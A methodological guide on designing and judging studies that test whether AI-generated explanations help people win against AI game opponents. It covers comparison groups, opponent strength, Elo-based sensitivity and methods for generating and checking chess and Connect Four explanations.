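# Do AI explanations help people win against an AI opponent? How to design and judge win-rate studies

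## What the studies ask and how they are built

In a win-rate study of AI explanations, people play a competitive game against a computer program, some with machine-generated explanations and some without, and researchers compare how often each group wins. These studies are part of explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people.

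*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) reports a win-rate study in chess. Sixty people played endgames, positions with few pieces left on the board, against the program Stockfish on three consecutive days. One group got no help, another saw the best move highlighted, and two more saw the highlighted move with a written reason for it. Each session also included games without help, and the researchers compared the groups' winning percentages in those games.

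### The basic terms

In adversarial games such as chess, Othello and Connect Four, one side's gain is the other side's loss. A beginner can learn the rules of Othello or Connect Four in minutes. An agent is an AI system that chooses moves in a game. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick a move in each position, and is often a trained neural network. An engine, such as Stockfish, is a program that searches a game and scores positions and moves.

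An engine can also act as an agent by playing its own top-scored move. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) point out that querying an engine in every possible position would yield a complete strategy, with a move for each. That list would be too long for anyone to read, so any description short enough for a person to use leaves out part of the strategy. Cui and colleagues warn that a plausible-sounding description can omit the detail a player needs.

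An episode is one play of the game or puzzle, from its starting position to its result. A full game of chess is one episode, and so is an endgame that begins with six pieces.

A recommendation is a suggested move without a reason. An explanation is information about why a move is good, or about how an agent chooses its moves. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) separated the two in an experiment on Connect Four, where players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. One group saw only the move an expert program was about to make. Two other groups saw sentences such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance". Some authors call a bare move an "action-based explanation", so readers have to check what the participants saw.

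Win rate is the share of episodes a player wins, with draws counted by a stated rule. Das and Chernova counted draws and games that reached the move limit as half a win each. Under that rule, a player with four wins, two draws and four losses has a win rate of 50%. If draws count as zero, the win rate is 40%.

### Three questions that share the design

Studies of assisted performance measure how well a person plays while the explanation or adviser is available. An improvement in assisted performance is the easiest effect to produce. If a strong engine recommends a move every turn and the player copies it, the win rate will usually rise whether or not the player reads the reasons. To show that the reasons helped, a study needs a comparison group that gets the same moves without them.

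To learn whether an explanation leaves players better once it is gone, researchers need to measure unassisted performance, which is how well a person plays after the explanation or adviser has been removed. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave people one Connect Four or Othello puzzle with an AI coach they could chat with, then one or two related puzzles without it. The coach always knew the best move and would give it on request. People who asked directly for solutions tended to do worse on the later puzzles, while people who thought aloud tended to do better. These are correlations, and stronger players may talk to a coach differently, but they are still a reason not to treat a good assisted score as a sign of learning.

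One question is whether knowing how a particular AI opponent chooses its moves helps a person beat it. Cui and colleagues give a small example from tic-tac-toe, in which the agent moves second and follows a fixed list of priorities: win if possible, otherwise block, otherwise take the centre, then a corner, then a side. The agent draws against a person who opens in the centre, but loses to one who opens in a corner and then takes the opposite corner. It responds by taking a third corner, which threatens to complete a line, and when the person blocks that line, they get two winning threats at once. Anyone who has read the list can win this way without getting any better at tic-tac-toe.

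This kind of weakness is called exploitability, meaning how badly a strategy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. A highly exploitable strategy can still do very well against every opponent it has met so far. For example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs that won more than 97% of games against the superhuman Go program KataGo without playing Go well, using a method that human experts could carry out unaided.

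An invented example shows how much the three answers can differ. An agent plays Connect Four well, except that it never blocks a diagonal of three discs when the fourth square lies in an edge column. A researcher puts novices into four groups. Everyone plays this agent with whatever help their group receives, then plays it again without help, and finally plays a second agent, also without help. The second agent doesn't have this flaw but beats untrained novices just as often as the first. The win rates might look like this.

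| What the group sees | Flawed agent, help on screen | Flawed agent, help removed | Second agent, help removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The best move each turn, with a reason | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| General patterns, such as how to make two threats at once | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| A note describing the flaw | 60% | 60% | 20% |

People who saw the best move each turn won most of their games but learned nothing. People who read the note on the opponent's flaw kept their whole advantage after the note disappeared, since one sentence is easy to remember, but lost it all when the opponent changed. Only those who studied general patterns became better Connect Four players, though they had the lowest win rate of the three helped groups while the help was on screen.

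The patterns would have ranked last if a study had counted only the assisted games, and the note would have ranked first if it had counted only unassisted games against the same opponent. A competent experiment could produce any of these results, so "explanations raised the win rate" means little unless readers know when the researchers counted the wins and against which opponent.

### Explaining an adviser and explaining the opponent

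The example mixes explanations from an adviser with explanations of the opponent. An adviser gives reasons for moves the player could make. These reasons can teach the player what a good move looks like in the current position and, if they generalise, patterns that work against any opponent. Explanations of the opponent describe how it picks its moves. They can teach the player to predict its replies and to steer the game towards positions it handles badly.

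Whether an explanation is an adviser's or is about the opponent depends on its content, not on which program produces it. In the chess study by Das and Chernova, Stockfish both played the opposing pieces and supplied the recommended moves. In the Connect Four experiment, people played against an agent trained with the learning algorithm MuZero, and the expert whose moves they watched was also a trained agent. The explanations in both studies were about good play, not the opponent's weaknesses. A practical test is to imagine replacing the opponent with a different one of equal strength. An adviser's explanation would remain just as useful, while one about the opponent would lose its value.

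The two overlap when the opponent is strong, because a person who learns how a strong agent chooses its moves also learns something about how to play. But an explanation cannot reveal flaws in an opponent that has none. In the puzzles of Li and colleagues, the computer followed an optimal strategy worked out in advance, so a description of its policy might have made its replies easier to foresee but could not have pointed to a mistake.

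Explanations of the opponent are much rarer in experiments that measure how well people play. An early attempt is *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (2019), in which 35 people played one round of a game with hints and one without. The software generated the hints live from a background exchange of arguments between the player's own agent and the autonomous opponent, and the researchers recorded remaining fuel, collisions and time. Even the version without hints showed the opponent's path and properties, so the comparison measured what the hints added to that information. Other researchers have tested whether people understand an agent without asking them to beat it, as in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), in which people predicted the agent's next move.

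The cleanest design for isolating the effect of knowing the opponent uses no people. *RevengeBench* (2026) has AI challengers write code that plays against a fixed target program for five rounds of thirty games. Some challengers get only the rules, some also get a reconstruction of the target's code, and some get the real code. The real code gives perfect knowledge of the target, so if it does not help, the game is poorly suited to studying knowledge of an opponent. A study with people could include a similar condition, but few players could use a neural network's weights or a page of code, so the nearest equivalent is a plain, correct statement of the opponent's flaw.

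### Why researchers measure play at all

Much of the research on explaining game agents relies on questionnaires, which cost far less than tournaments. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that ratings of confidence or understanding reveal users' opinions but don't show whether the explanation works. They want researchers to measure what they call actionability, an explanation's ability to change what people do.

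An experiment supports their worry. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practised chess puzzles with an AI assistant and then solved test puzzles alone. When someone chose a wrong move in practice, the assistant recommended another. Some people saw only the recommended move. Others also saw either an empty, or "placebic", explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or a real one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (a fork attacks two pieces at once). Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. On the test, which rewarded speed and few moves, people who had seen real explanations scored higher than those who had seen empty ones (0.129 against 0.102). People who had seen no explanations scored 0.110, which was not significantly lower than the score with real explanations.

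The chess result is uncertain because the researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of errors. The same team, Shymanski, Brue and Sen, found stronger evidence of a similar split in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), where they asked 189 people to pick the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. Real explanations led to smaller errors on a later test than empty ones did, but people rated the two as equally satisfying.

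People also misjudge their own progress and understanding. In the Connect Four experiment by Das and colleagues, participants in all five groups tended to agree that their play had improved, including those who had watched the expert without any explanation. But from before to after, the average score changed by about −0.04 for people who saw no explanation and about +0.22 for people who saw the system's reasons. These figures are rough because each group had fifteen people. The score gave points for useful moves such as blocks, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more wins. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found no correlation between how well people said they understood explanations and how accurately they named the goal of an agent that played Ms. Pacman.

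A win does not by itself show that an explanation helped. Gyevnar and Towers note that people can complete a task without using the explanation at all, and a talented or lucky player can win with or without one. Measured performance is evidence about explanations only when a comparable group has played the same opponent without them.

### The decisions a designer must make

The order matters, because each choice narrows the ones after it.

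1. **The question.** The designer decides whether the study is about help on screen, learning that lasts, or knowledge of a particular opponent. One study can cover more than one of these, but each needs its own set of games.
2. **The source of the explanation.** An adviser suits a study of help or of general learning. A study of opponent knowledge needs explanations of the agent that people will actually face.
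3. **The game and the opponent.** Novices must be able to learn the rules quickly and to win some of the time. If the study concerns opponent knowledge, the agent also needs a weakness that a person could use.
4. **The explanations and the comparison groups.** A group with no help shows whether the whole package works. A group with recommendations alone shows whether the reasons add anything, and a group with empty explanations shows whether their content does.
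5. **The order of play.** A pre-test, meaning scored episodes before anyone sees an explanation, measures starting skill. Games with help and games without it follow, and if the claim is about general skill, so do games against an unfamiliar opponent.
6. **The outcome.** The designer writes down what counts as a win, how to treat draws and games that hit a move limit, and which finer score, if any, will sit beside the win rate. This has to happen before the first result comes in.
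7. **The number of people, the number of episodes each, and the analysis.** Ten games by one person carry less information than one game each by ten people, because a strong player tends to win most of the ten and a weak player tends to lose them.

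## Choosing the game and the strength of the AI opponent

The game has to be easy to learn but hard enough that help makes a difference. Li and colleagues set both requirements before choosing Connect Four and Othello. They also needed a known best move in each position to score people's choices against, and closely matched positions that people had not yet seen, to test them again after taking the coach away.

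Chess meets all of these requirements except the first. Das and Chernova cite estimates that mastering it takes ten years or 5,000 hours of practice. So they admitted only people who passed a short test on the rules, and they used only endgames. But chess has very strong engines, public player ratings and billions of recorded human games.

Some psychologists who study planning use a simpler game called four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board. The rules are short, but *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* estimates that the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, far too many to memorise. The paper's data come from a phone app on which 1.2 million people played almost 11 million games against a computer, so the game holds people's interest without payment.

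### Full games, endgames and puzzles

A full game tests a player's overall skill, but it takes a long time and yields only one win or loss. Two participants who start from the same position will usually face different problems after a few moves, and one early blunder can outweigh twenty good decisions.

Endgames avoid most of this because everyone starts with the same problem and still plays to a real result. Das and Chernova fitted nine endgames into a session of 15 to 20 minutes, averaging six moves per game. They chose boards that a perfect player could win in fewer than five moves, and they stopped each game after ten because novices can otherwise move pieces indefinitely.

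Puzzles are shorter still, and Cui and colleagues prefer them for experiments because good and bad moves lead to very different positions. But their chess puzzles end after a set number of moves, usually before anyone has won, so a study that uses them has to rely on an engine's estimate of who stands better instead of a win rate. Li and colleagues gave people a fixed number of moves in Connect Four, but let them play Othello to the end because a beginner's final result is hard to predict from the middle of the game.

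Endgames played to a finish are the best choice for most win-rate studies, but studies of explanations about openings or long-term plans need full games.

The choice of starting positions also affects the size of the effect. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) compared two ways of suggesting a single chess move. One suggested Stockfish's best move, and the other suggested the move most likely to work out well for someone of the player's strength. In simulations on ordinary positions, their win rates differed by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a test with people could need tens of thousands of games to detect a difference this small, so they picked positions where their model predicted a gap of at least 20 points. With 20 players and 600 games, they found a clear difference for players rated below 2000.

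The researchers chose positions where they expected the suggestions to have a large effect. This is a sensible way to find out whether an effect exists, but it can't show how much the suggestions would add in an ordinary game. Anyone who selects positions this way should fix the selection rule in advance and report it with the result.

### How the wrong opponent hides an effect

The Elo rating system, which chess players use to measure strength, shows how much the opponent matters. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), a study of chess players who seek AI feedback on their games, explains how to turn two ratings into an expected score. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then

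A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

The score is A's share of the available points, with a draw worth half a win.

Suppose an explanation makes people 50 rating points stronger. A player who was evenly matched with the opponent would go from an expected score of 50% to 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 1/1.75, or about 57%.

For a player who starts 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The same improvement narrows the gap to 350 points. 10^0.875 is about 7.5, so the expected score rises to 1/8.5, or about 12%. The player has learned just as much, but the win rate has risen by less than three percentage points.

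| Player's rating compared with the opponent's | Score before | Score after gaining 50 points | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 lower | 9% | 12% | 2.7 |
| 200 lower | 24% | 30% | 5.6 |
| Equal | 50% | 57% | 7.1 |
| 200 higher | 76% | 81% | 4.9 |
| 400 higher | 91% | 93% | 2.1 |

Sensitivity falls a little less than the last column suggests, because results also vary less when nearly everyone loses. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, detecting the improvement takes about 2.7 times as many games with players who start 400 points behind as with players who start level.

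The formula also overstates a person's chances against very strong opponents, since it never gives an expected score of zero. A program that plays perfectly never loses from a position where it can force at least a draw, so a person could improve a great deal against it and still never win. In the Othello study by Li and colleagues, the computer played optimally and a player needed more than 32 of the 64 discs to win. The median participant averaged 28.5 discs over the two puzzles without help. Counting only wins would have missed much of the variation between these players, and the researchers used the number of discs as their outcome instead.

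The opposite problem appears in *RuleSmith* (2026), which describes a method for balancing the two sides of a small strategy game by having language models play each other. Three of its authors also played against the models. They won 55 of 60 games (92%) against the smaller model and 48 of 60 (80%) against the larger one. Because of this ceiling, an explanation tested on these players against the smaller model could have raised their win rate by 8 points at most. The three had helped to build the game, so their results don't show how well the public would do.

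The models had looked like respectable opponents in tests without human players. They won every listed match-up against a program that moved at random, and between 54% and 78% of games against one that followed simple hand-written rules. The game was also close to even when two copies of the larger model played each other. But only games against people like the intended participants could have shown how easily experienced people would beat the models.

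### Setting the level with a pilot

A pilot is a small trial run before the main study. Its purpose here is to find an opponent that people beat about half the time without help.

A workable pilot might have 24 people from the same pool as the main study, none of whom will take part in it. Each person plays four games against each of three versions of the opponent, in random order. That gives 96 games per version, enough to estimate each win rate to within about 10 percentage points, or somewhat more because the same person's games tend to have similar results. If people win 78%, 55% and 22% of the time, the middle version is the one to use.

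The designer should also look at individual players' win rates, because the average can hide large differences between them. An average of 50% could mean that everyone wins half their games, or that half the people win nearly all of theirs and the rest almost none. In the second case, the opponent is too weak or too strong for almost everyone. The designer can then recruit players from a narrower range of skill, or give stronger and weaker players different opponents.

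People need practice games before the scored ones. In RuleSmith, most of the models' wins came in participants' first games, before the participants had paid attention to the scoring rules. A pilot without practice games would make such an opponent look much stronger than it is. Das and colleagues gave each participant two practice games of Connect Four before the scored ones.

A pilot test with a few players who see the planned help on screen is also worthwhile. If people who see recommended moves win 98% of their games, adding reasons can't raise that figure much, and the study will find no difference between showing moves with reasons and without them. A stronger opponent would fix this. Lowering the unaided win rate from 50% to 35% makes the study only slightly less sensitive, because a small gain in skill still raises the win rate about 90% as much as it would at 50%.

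Simulated players are a poor substitute for a pilot study with real players. Narayanan and colleagues' model predicted a gap of at least 20 points between the two kinds of suggestion at every rating level. With real players, the gap was more than 35 points at the lowest level and absent at the highest.

### Optimal, weakened, human-like and adaptive opponents

An optimal opponent always plays a best move. It is easy to describe and reproduce, and in a small enough game the designer can work out all its replies in advance, so participants don't have to wait for its moves. People can beat it only from positions that are already winning for them, like the endgames Das and Chernova used. They can't recover from a mistake that gives up the win, so the win rate measures how often they avoid such mistakes. An optimal opponent also has no flaws for an explanation to reveal.

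The simplest way to weaken an engine is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) used Stockfish with a search depth of one as a stand-in for a novice and matched it against deeper versions. The shallow version usually lost quickly, particularly against the deepest one. Such lopsided games leave few decisions for an explanation to influence. Another method is to make the engine choose a random move some of the time. This lowers its win rate smoothly, but the engine then gives away pieces for no reason while otherwise playing very well, and people may win by waiting for the next blunder. For research on opponent knowledge, a planted flaw is better than either method because the designer knows exactly what it is.

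Human-like opponents learn from records of human games and make the kinds of mistakes people make. Chess has more of them than other games. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2, which predicts the moves of players in 11 rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Matilda* (2026) names its successor, Maia-3, as the most accurate predictor of human moves. Maia-3 uses the design in *Chessformer* (2026). For other games, the four-in-a-row app used an opponent based on a model of human planning, and a human-like network exists for Go.

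Such a program can be stronger than its label suggests. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that Maia-1100, an earlier version trained on games by players rated around 1100, has a rating of about 1600 on chess platforms. A likely reason is that weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move among them is better than the move a single weak player makes. By the Elo formula, someone rated 1100 who expected an even match would score about 5% against an opponent rated 1600.

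Adaptive opponents adjust to the person they are playing. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess AI that takes the player's rating as an input and aims to win about half its games at every level. Over 7,483 online games with 2,412 people, the best version came within 49 rating points of its opponents on average, which gives the stronger side an expected score of 57%. Other opponents adapt during the experiment, as in *Schema-based predictive eye movements support sequential memory encoding*, where people played four-in-a-row over several sessions against a computer whose level moved up or down to match their skill.

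### Keeping the opponent the same for every group

The opponent's policy has to stay fixed across groups. If one group faces a weaker opponent, nobody can tell whether a difference in win rate came from the explanations.

If the opponent keeps adapting to the player, groups can face opponents of different strength even when they all get the same software. Suppose explanations make people 100 rating points stronger. They start to win more, the program becomes 100 points stronger in response, and their win rate drifts back to 50%. The group without explanations also wins 50%, so the study finds no effect even though the explanations helped.

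When the opponent adapts to the player, improvement shows up in the opponent's level. A designer who wants to keep an adaptive opponent should therefore compare the level each group can hold at a 50% win rate. A rating can serve the same purpose. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports how well people with damage to part of the frontal lobe played four-in-a-row as Elo ratings, which put players on a common scale. Adaptation is a worse problem for studies of what players know about the opponent, because a correct description of the opponent may be wrong a few days later.

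The program can adapt to each person without losing the comparison if it does so in games played before anyone sees an explanation, and then stays at the level it has reached. Narayanan and colleagues did something similar. They chose positions and opponents based on each player's existing rating, then randomly assigned the kinds of suggestion within that player's games, so the kind of suggestion did not affect which opponent a player met.

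Strength can also change by accident. An engine that searches for one second per move plays better on a faster computer. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of continuations Allie examined rather than its search time. Designers should also record the exact version of the program and ensure that each group moves first equally often, since the first move can be an advantage.

A fixed policy can still vary its moves. If it makes the same moves every time and every game starts from the same position, a person who happens to find one winning sequence can repeat it for the rest of the session. Das and Chernova never used the same board twice. Choosing at random among equally good replies also works, as long as the program follows the same rule for every group.

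### Why beating one opponent may not be a general skill

A fixed opponent makes the comparison fair, but people can also learn its specific patterns. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had people play rock-paper-scissors against computers, some of which followed exploitable patterns. People learned to beat the predictable computers, even when this meant going against the common habits of repeating a winning choice and dropping a losing one. So a group without explanations may also get better at beating a flawed opponent, and a rising win rate doesn't prove that people play better in general.

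Rock-paper-scissors also shows that results against one opponent can reveal little about a player. Cui and colleagues point out that a player who always chooses rock will break even against a computer that picks all three options equally often, but will lose to one that plays paper. The same player wins every round against a computer that always plays scissors. The same strategy therefore scores 50%, 0% or 100%, depending on the opponent.

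Exploitability removes this dependence on the chosen opponent by looking only at the worst case:

exploitability = the best score any strategy can guarantee − this strategy's score against its worst opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability guarantees an average score of 50% against any opponent, so its exploitability is zero. Always playing rock scores 0% against paper, so its exploitability is 50 percentage points. A study that used only a computer opponent that plays at random would rate the two strategies equal.

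The same thing happens in games of pure skill. Cui and colleagues' list of tic-tac-toe priorities fails against the right play from a corner. If an explanation taught novices this list and the computer always opened in the centre, they would draw every game and look perfectly competent. Even strong players can have exploitable weaknesses, as the successful attack on KataGo showed.

Nobody can measure a person's exploitability directly, because that would require knowing their move in every position that could arise. Cui and colleagues approximate it by testing players against several replies at each turn and continuing with the reply they handle worst. A win-rate study can partly check for exploitable weaknesses by ending with a second opponent that the participants have never seen.

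The second opponent should choose its moves differently from the first and not share its known flaws. For example, if the first plays like a human, the second could be an engine with a limited search. The pilot should show that people without help beat both about equally often. Every group then plays the second opponent without explanations. These games come last so that nobody can learn from them before the other results are in.

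Win rates against the new opponent should be compared between groups, because everyone's win rate may fall against an unfamiliar opponent, whether or not they saw explanations. If the explanation group still wins more often than the others, its members have learned something that carries over to at least one other opponent. If its lead disappears, they may have learned only how to beat the first opponent. But a lead can also disappear by chance when there are few games, so the study needs about as many games against the second opponent as against the first.

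## Producing the explanations and choosing what each group sees

Most machine-written explanations start from a program that can already find a good move. The designer then has to turn the program's output into text a person can read during a game. The four methods below come from published studies and go wrong in different ways. All of them reveal good moves along with the reasons, so the choice of comparison groups matters as much as the choice of method.

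### Filling in templates from an engine's score

Das and Chernova wrote the Rationale-Generating Algorithm (RGA) for their chess study. It relied on Stockfish's scoring formula, which combined more than 100 weighted factors.

1. Stockfish picks its best move, and RGA splits the score behind that move into factors. These include the number of legal moves the player has, danger to the king, and enemy pieces that nobody defends.
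2. RGA puts the factors on a common scale by subtracting each factor's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. Das and Chernova estimated both from 120 random positions.
3. RGA sorts the factors by weight and keeps the top k, where k is a number the designer chooses.
4. It puts each remaining factor into a sentence template, with one wording for factors that favour the move and another for factors that count against it.

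An example with invented numbers shows why the common scale matters. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves, where the average is 24 and the standard deviation is 6. That factor scores (30 − 24)/6 = 1. An advanced pawn has a raw value of only 0.7, but the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so it scores (0.7 − 0.1)/0.2 = 3 and RGA would mention it first.

Das and Chernova illustrate the template with "A boat can help cross the river because it floats on water". A chess version would be something like "Moving the pawn to a7 helps because the pawn can become a queen next turn".

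The scoring formula had no factor for checkmate, so a second version, RGA+, adds three facts supplied by people who know chess: whether the move captures a piece, gives check, or leads to checkmate on that turn or soon after. These facts get higher weights than Stockfish's own factors, so they appear first. Both versions can also warn a player whose intended move ranks in the bottom third of legal moves.

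The method works only with an engine whose score splits into factors that people can name. Even then, the factors describe a position, but the engine also searches ahead to choose its moves. A move may be best because of something that happens three turns later, and no factor will show it. A factor can also be large for every legal move, so it doesn't explain why this move beats the others. A designer can avoid this by calculating the same factors for the second-best move and dropping those that barely differ.

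### Retrieving the closest sentence

State2Explanation, the method Das and colleagues used for Connect Four, starts from a short list of concepts. Each concept must make sense to people who know the game, relate to winning or losing, and apply to many positions. In chess, "king safety" qualifies, but "knight on a4" doesn't, because it has no stated connection to winning.

For Connect Four, the researchers chose five concepts: winning, blocking an opponent's win, holding the centre, making three in a row, and making three in a row that the opponent has already blocked. Some moves combine two concepts and others have none, which gives nine possible sentences. One is "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win".

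The program learns from examples which sentence fits which move. A trained agent played games, and simple rules labelled its moves, producing 327,638 correct pairs of a move and a sentence. The researchers also paired each move with the eight wrong sentences, producing about 2.6 million mismatched pairs.

One neural network then turns the boards before and after a move into a list of 16 numbers. Another turns a sentence into 16 numbers. Each list acts as the coordinates of a point, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

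(distance between the move's point and the sentence's point − y)²

Here y is 0 for a correct pair and 1 for a mismatch. Training therefore pulls a move towards its correct sentence and pushes it to a distance of about 1 from the others. For a new move, the program finds the nearest of the nine sentences and displays it with the right column number.

Because people wrote the sentences in advance, the program can't mention a piece or rule that doesn't exist. Its only possible mistake is to pick the wrong sentence. But the list of concepts is small. About 49% of the correctly labelled moves had no concept, and the sentence for these moves is "a generic move not tied to a particular strategy". If the games people watch look like the training games, they get no real reason for about half the moves. The list also has no concept for making two threats at once, and Das and colleagues leave moves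 that only help several turns later to future work.

### Describing a plan with a language model

The first two methods explain one move at a time. Cui and colleagues wanted to describe a plan, including what to do after different replies from the opponent. They call this "strategy verbalization".

An engine can supply the plan as a tree in which each branch is a possible sequence of moves. On the player's turns, the tree includes only the engine's best move. The opponent could make any legal move, and a typical chess position offers about 35, so Cui and colleagues keep only the opponent's best k replies, usually three.

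For a puzzle in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again, the tree then contains 1 + k + k moves. That is 7 when k is 3, compared with 71 when all 35 replies are kept. If each side gets one more move, the totals are 25 and 2,521.

The researchers give a language model the pruned tree and the starting position and ask it to describe the strategy so that another player can follow it. In one puzzle, White can capture with the queen. If Black takes the queen, White's knight attacks Black's king and queen at once, then captures the queen. OpenAI's model o3 began its description with "Start by playing 1.Qxd5, grabbing the d-pawn and challenging Black's queen", then gave answers to three of Black's replies. A children's chess book covers the same puzzle in one sentence, which calls the capture a "temporary sacrifice" and explains the knight's double attack.

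Language models write fluently and can cover situations that no template was written for. But they can get the board wrong, for example by calling a knight on d5 a pawn.

### Letting people question a coach

Li and colleagues let players decide what to ask the coach, the language model GPT-5.5. With each message, the model received a picture of the board and the best next move, which a separate program had worked out beforehand. The researchers instructed the model to help players reason, for example by explaining that nobody can flip a disc in a corner of the Othello board. They also allowed it to give the answer on request and told it to be as brief as possible, since players had little time.

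One player opened with "where?!" and got the reply "Play b7", followed by a one-sentence reason. Another proposed the square g2 because it would flip the most discs. The reply contained a warning that g2 was next to an empty corner and a question about whether White could take that corner next.

The wording of the question has a large effect on the explanation. Li and colleagues rewrote real messages and resent them to the coach with the same board and earlier conversation. When they changed a question about a particular move, such as "Would a7 be a good move now?", into an open request for a move, the share of replies that named the best move rose from 46% to 94%. When they changed a question about the next move into one about the last move, the share that described the board rose from 16% to 94%, though this test used only 32 messages.

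Two people using the same chat coach can read very different explanations, so researchers should save every conversation and report how often the replies gave a move, a reason or a general principle. Otherwise readers can't tell what the group with the coach received.

### Checking the text before anyone plays

A recommended move can be good even when the reason given for it is false. A strong program supplies the move in all four methods, so researchers should mostly check the reasons.

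In Li and colleagues' transcripts, the coach recommended the best available move, b7, but gave a reason that was misleading at best. The coach's stated reason was that b7 "avoids handing White an easy corner right away". Another player got the same recommendation and played b7, and a few messages later the coach described a8, the corner next to b7, as "already-owned" by White.

A simple program can catch many factual errors by checking each piece, square and move in the text against the board and the rules. This would have caught the knight that o3 called a pawn. In another of Cui and colleagues' puzzles, o3 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b were given a list of themes instead of the engine's tree, and both recommended capturing with the queen, although the only legal capture was with the king. The program would have caught this worse error too.

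With a fixed set of sentences, researchers can measure how often the program picks the right one. The program in State2Explanation picked the right sentence for about 88% of Connect Four moves in testing. Always choosing the "generic move" sentence would have been right for about 49% of the labelled moves. When the researchers later used the program while training a new agent, it was wrong 13.9% of the time. It had the most trouble with moves that block an opponent's win and moves that make a blocked three in a row.

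At that error rate, someone who watches three games with 12 explained moves each would read about five wrong explanations. Suppose the expert blocks an opponent who is about to win, but the explanation describes the block as a generic move. The viewer may not notice the threat and may fail to block a similar one later. If the viewer were copying recommended moves, the wrong explanation wouldn't affect their play until the recommendations stopped. A good win rate with help on screen therefore doesn't show that the explanations were correct.

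Das and colleagues included a group that saw the correct sentences, and it improved about as much as the group that saw the sentences the program chose. That is reassuring, but with 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate harm from the program's choices.

Researchers who only want to know whether such explanations help people can avoid these errors by using the rules that labelled the training moves to pick the correct sentence. Retrieval is worth testing for games in which nobody can write such rules.

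Descriptions of a whole plan need a different kind of test because they can leave out a vital reply even when every statement in them is true. Cui and colleagues gave each description to a language model, had the model play the puzzle, and used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning from the final position. These are the average estimates when o3 played.

| What o3 received | Estimated chance of winning |
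|---|---|
| No description | 0.62 |
| The engine's tree | 0.85 |
| o3's description of the tree | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b's description, written from themes alone | 0.52 |
| The same kind of description after three rounds of self-correction | 0.42 |

Perfect play scored 0.88. The player did worse with descriptions written from themes alone than with no description, and self-correction made those descriptions even worse. Self-correction did improve o3's descriptions of the tree, from 0.81 to 0.85. So a model's review of its own text can't replace an outside check.

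This test can be run on every description, but it can't replace human readers. When Cui and colleagues tested players against several replies, people gained more from the book's explanations, while o3 gained more from the machine's. A strong player should therefore read a random sample of the text without knowing which method produced it. In a sample of 200 explanations, an error rate of 14% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 5 percentage points.

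The designer must also decide in advance whether to correct the errors or leave them in. With the errors corrected, the experiment tests good explanations rather than the system as it is. If they are left in, the paper should report the error rate for the explanations that participants saw.

### Separating the reason from the move

The simplest experiment compares people who get explanations with people who get nothing, but nearly every explanation of a good move also reveals the move. These two invented studies show the problem.

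| | No help | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 40% | 76% | 78% |
| Study B | 40% | 50% | 78% |

Without the middle column, both studies seem to show that explanations raise the win rate by 38 percentage points. In Study A, the recommendation accounts for 36 of those points and the reason for 2. In Study B, the recommendation accounts for 10 and the reason for 28.

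Study B's result could occur if people distrust a bare recommendation but follow it once they see a reason. The reason would then have made people copy the recommended move more often without teaching them anything, so researchers should record how often each group plays that move.

Taking the move out of the text rarely solves the problem. If a Connect Four player reads "Block your opponent's win", usually only one column will do that. Testing people in games without help doesn't solve it either, because they may have learned from the recommended moves rather than from the explanations.

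Cui and colleagues compared machine-written descriptions, human-written descriptions and no description. Li and colleagues compared people with and without the coach. Neither study had a group that received only moves, so any advantage over the group without help can only be attributed to the moves and reasons together.

### Building the comparison groups

A fuller design adds groups that differ from one another in one respect. Here is what each group might see when the opponent in Connect Four is about to win in column 6. The numbers are invented, and the machine explanation follows Das and colleagues' template.

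| Group | Text on screen |
|---|---|
| No help | None |
| Recommendation only | Play column 6. |
| Recommendation with values | Play column 6 (value 0.71). Next best: column 4 (value 0.22). |
| Irrelevant text | Play column 6. The board has six rows and seven columns. |
| Machine explanation | Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win. |
| Expert explanation | Play column 6. Your opponent has three in a row and will win there next turn. |

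The group without help shows how much people improve through practice alone, but "no help" needs a precise definition. In Das and colleagues' Connect Four experiment, even the group without explanations watched the expert play three games, so there was no practice-only group. The researchers didn't tell participants that the expert was an AI, to keep opinions about AI from affecting the results.

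A group that sees only the recommended moves lets researchers measure how much the moves help without reasons. This group must get the same moves as the groups that also see reasons, at the same point in each turn. If an explanation system also warns people about bad moves, as RGA can, this group needs the same warnings without the reasons. In Das and Chernova's study, people who saw only recommendations did not do significantly better than people who got no help.

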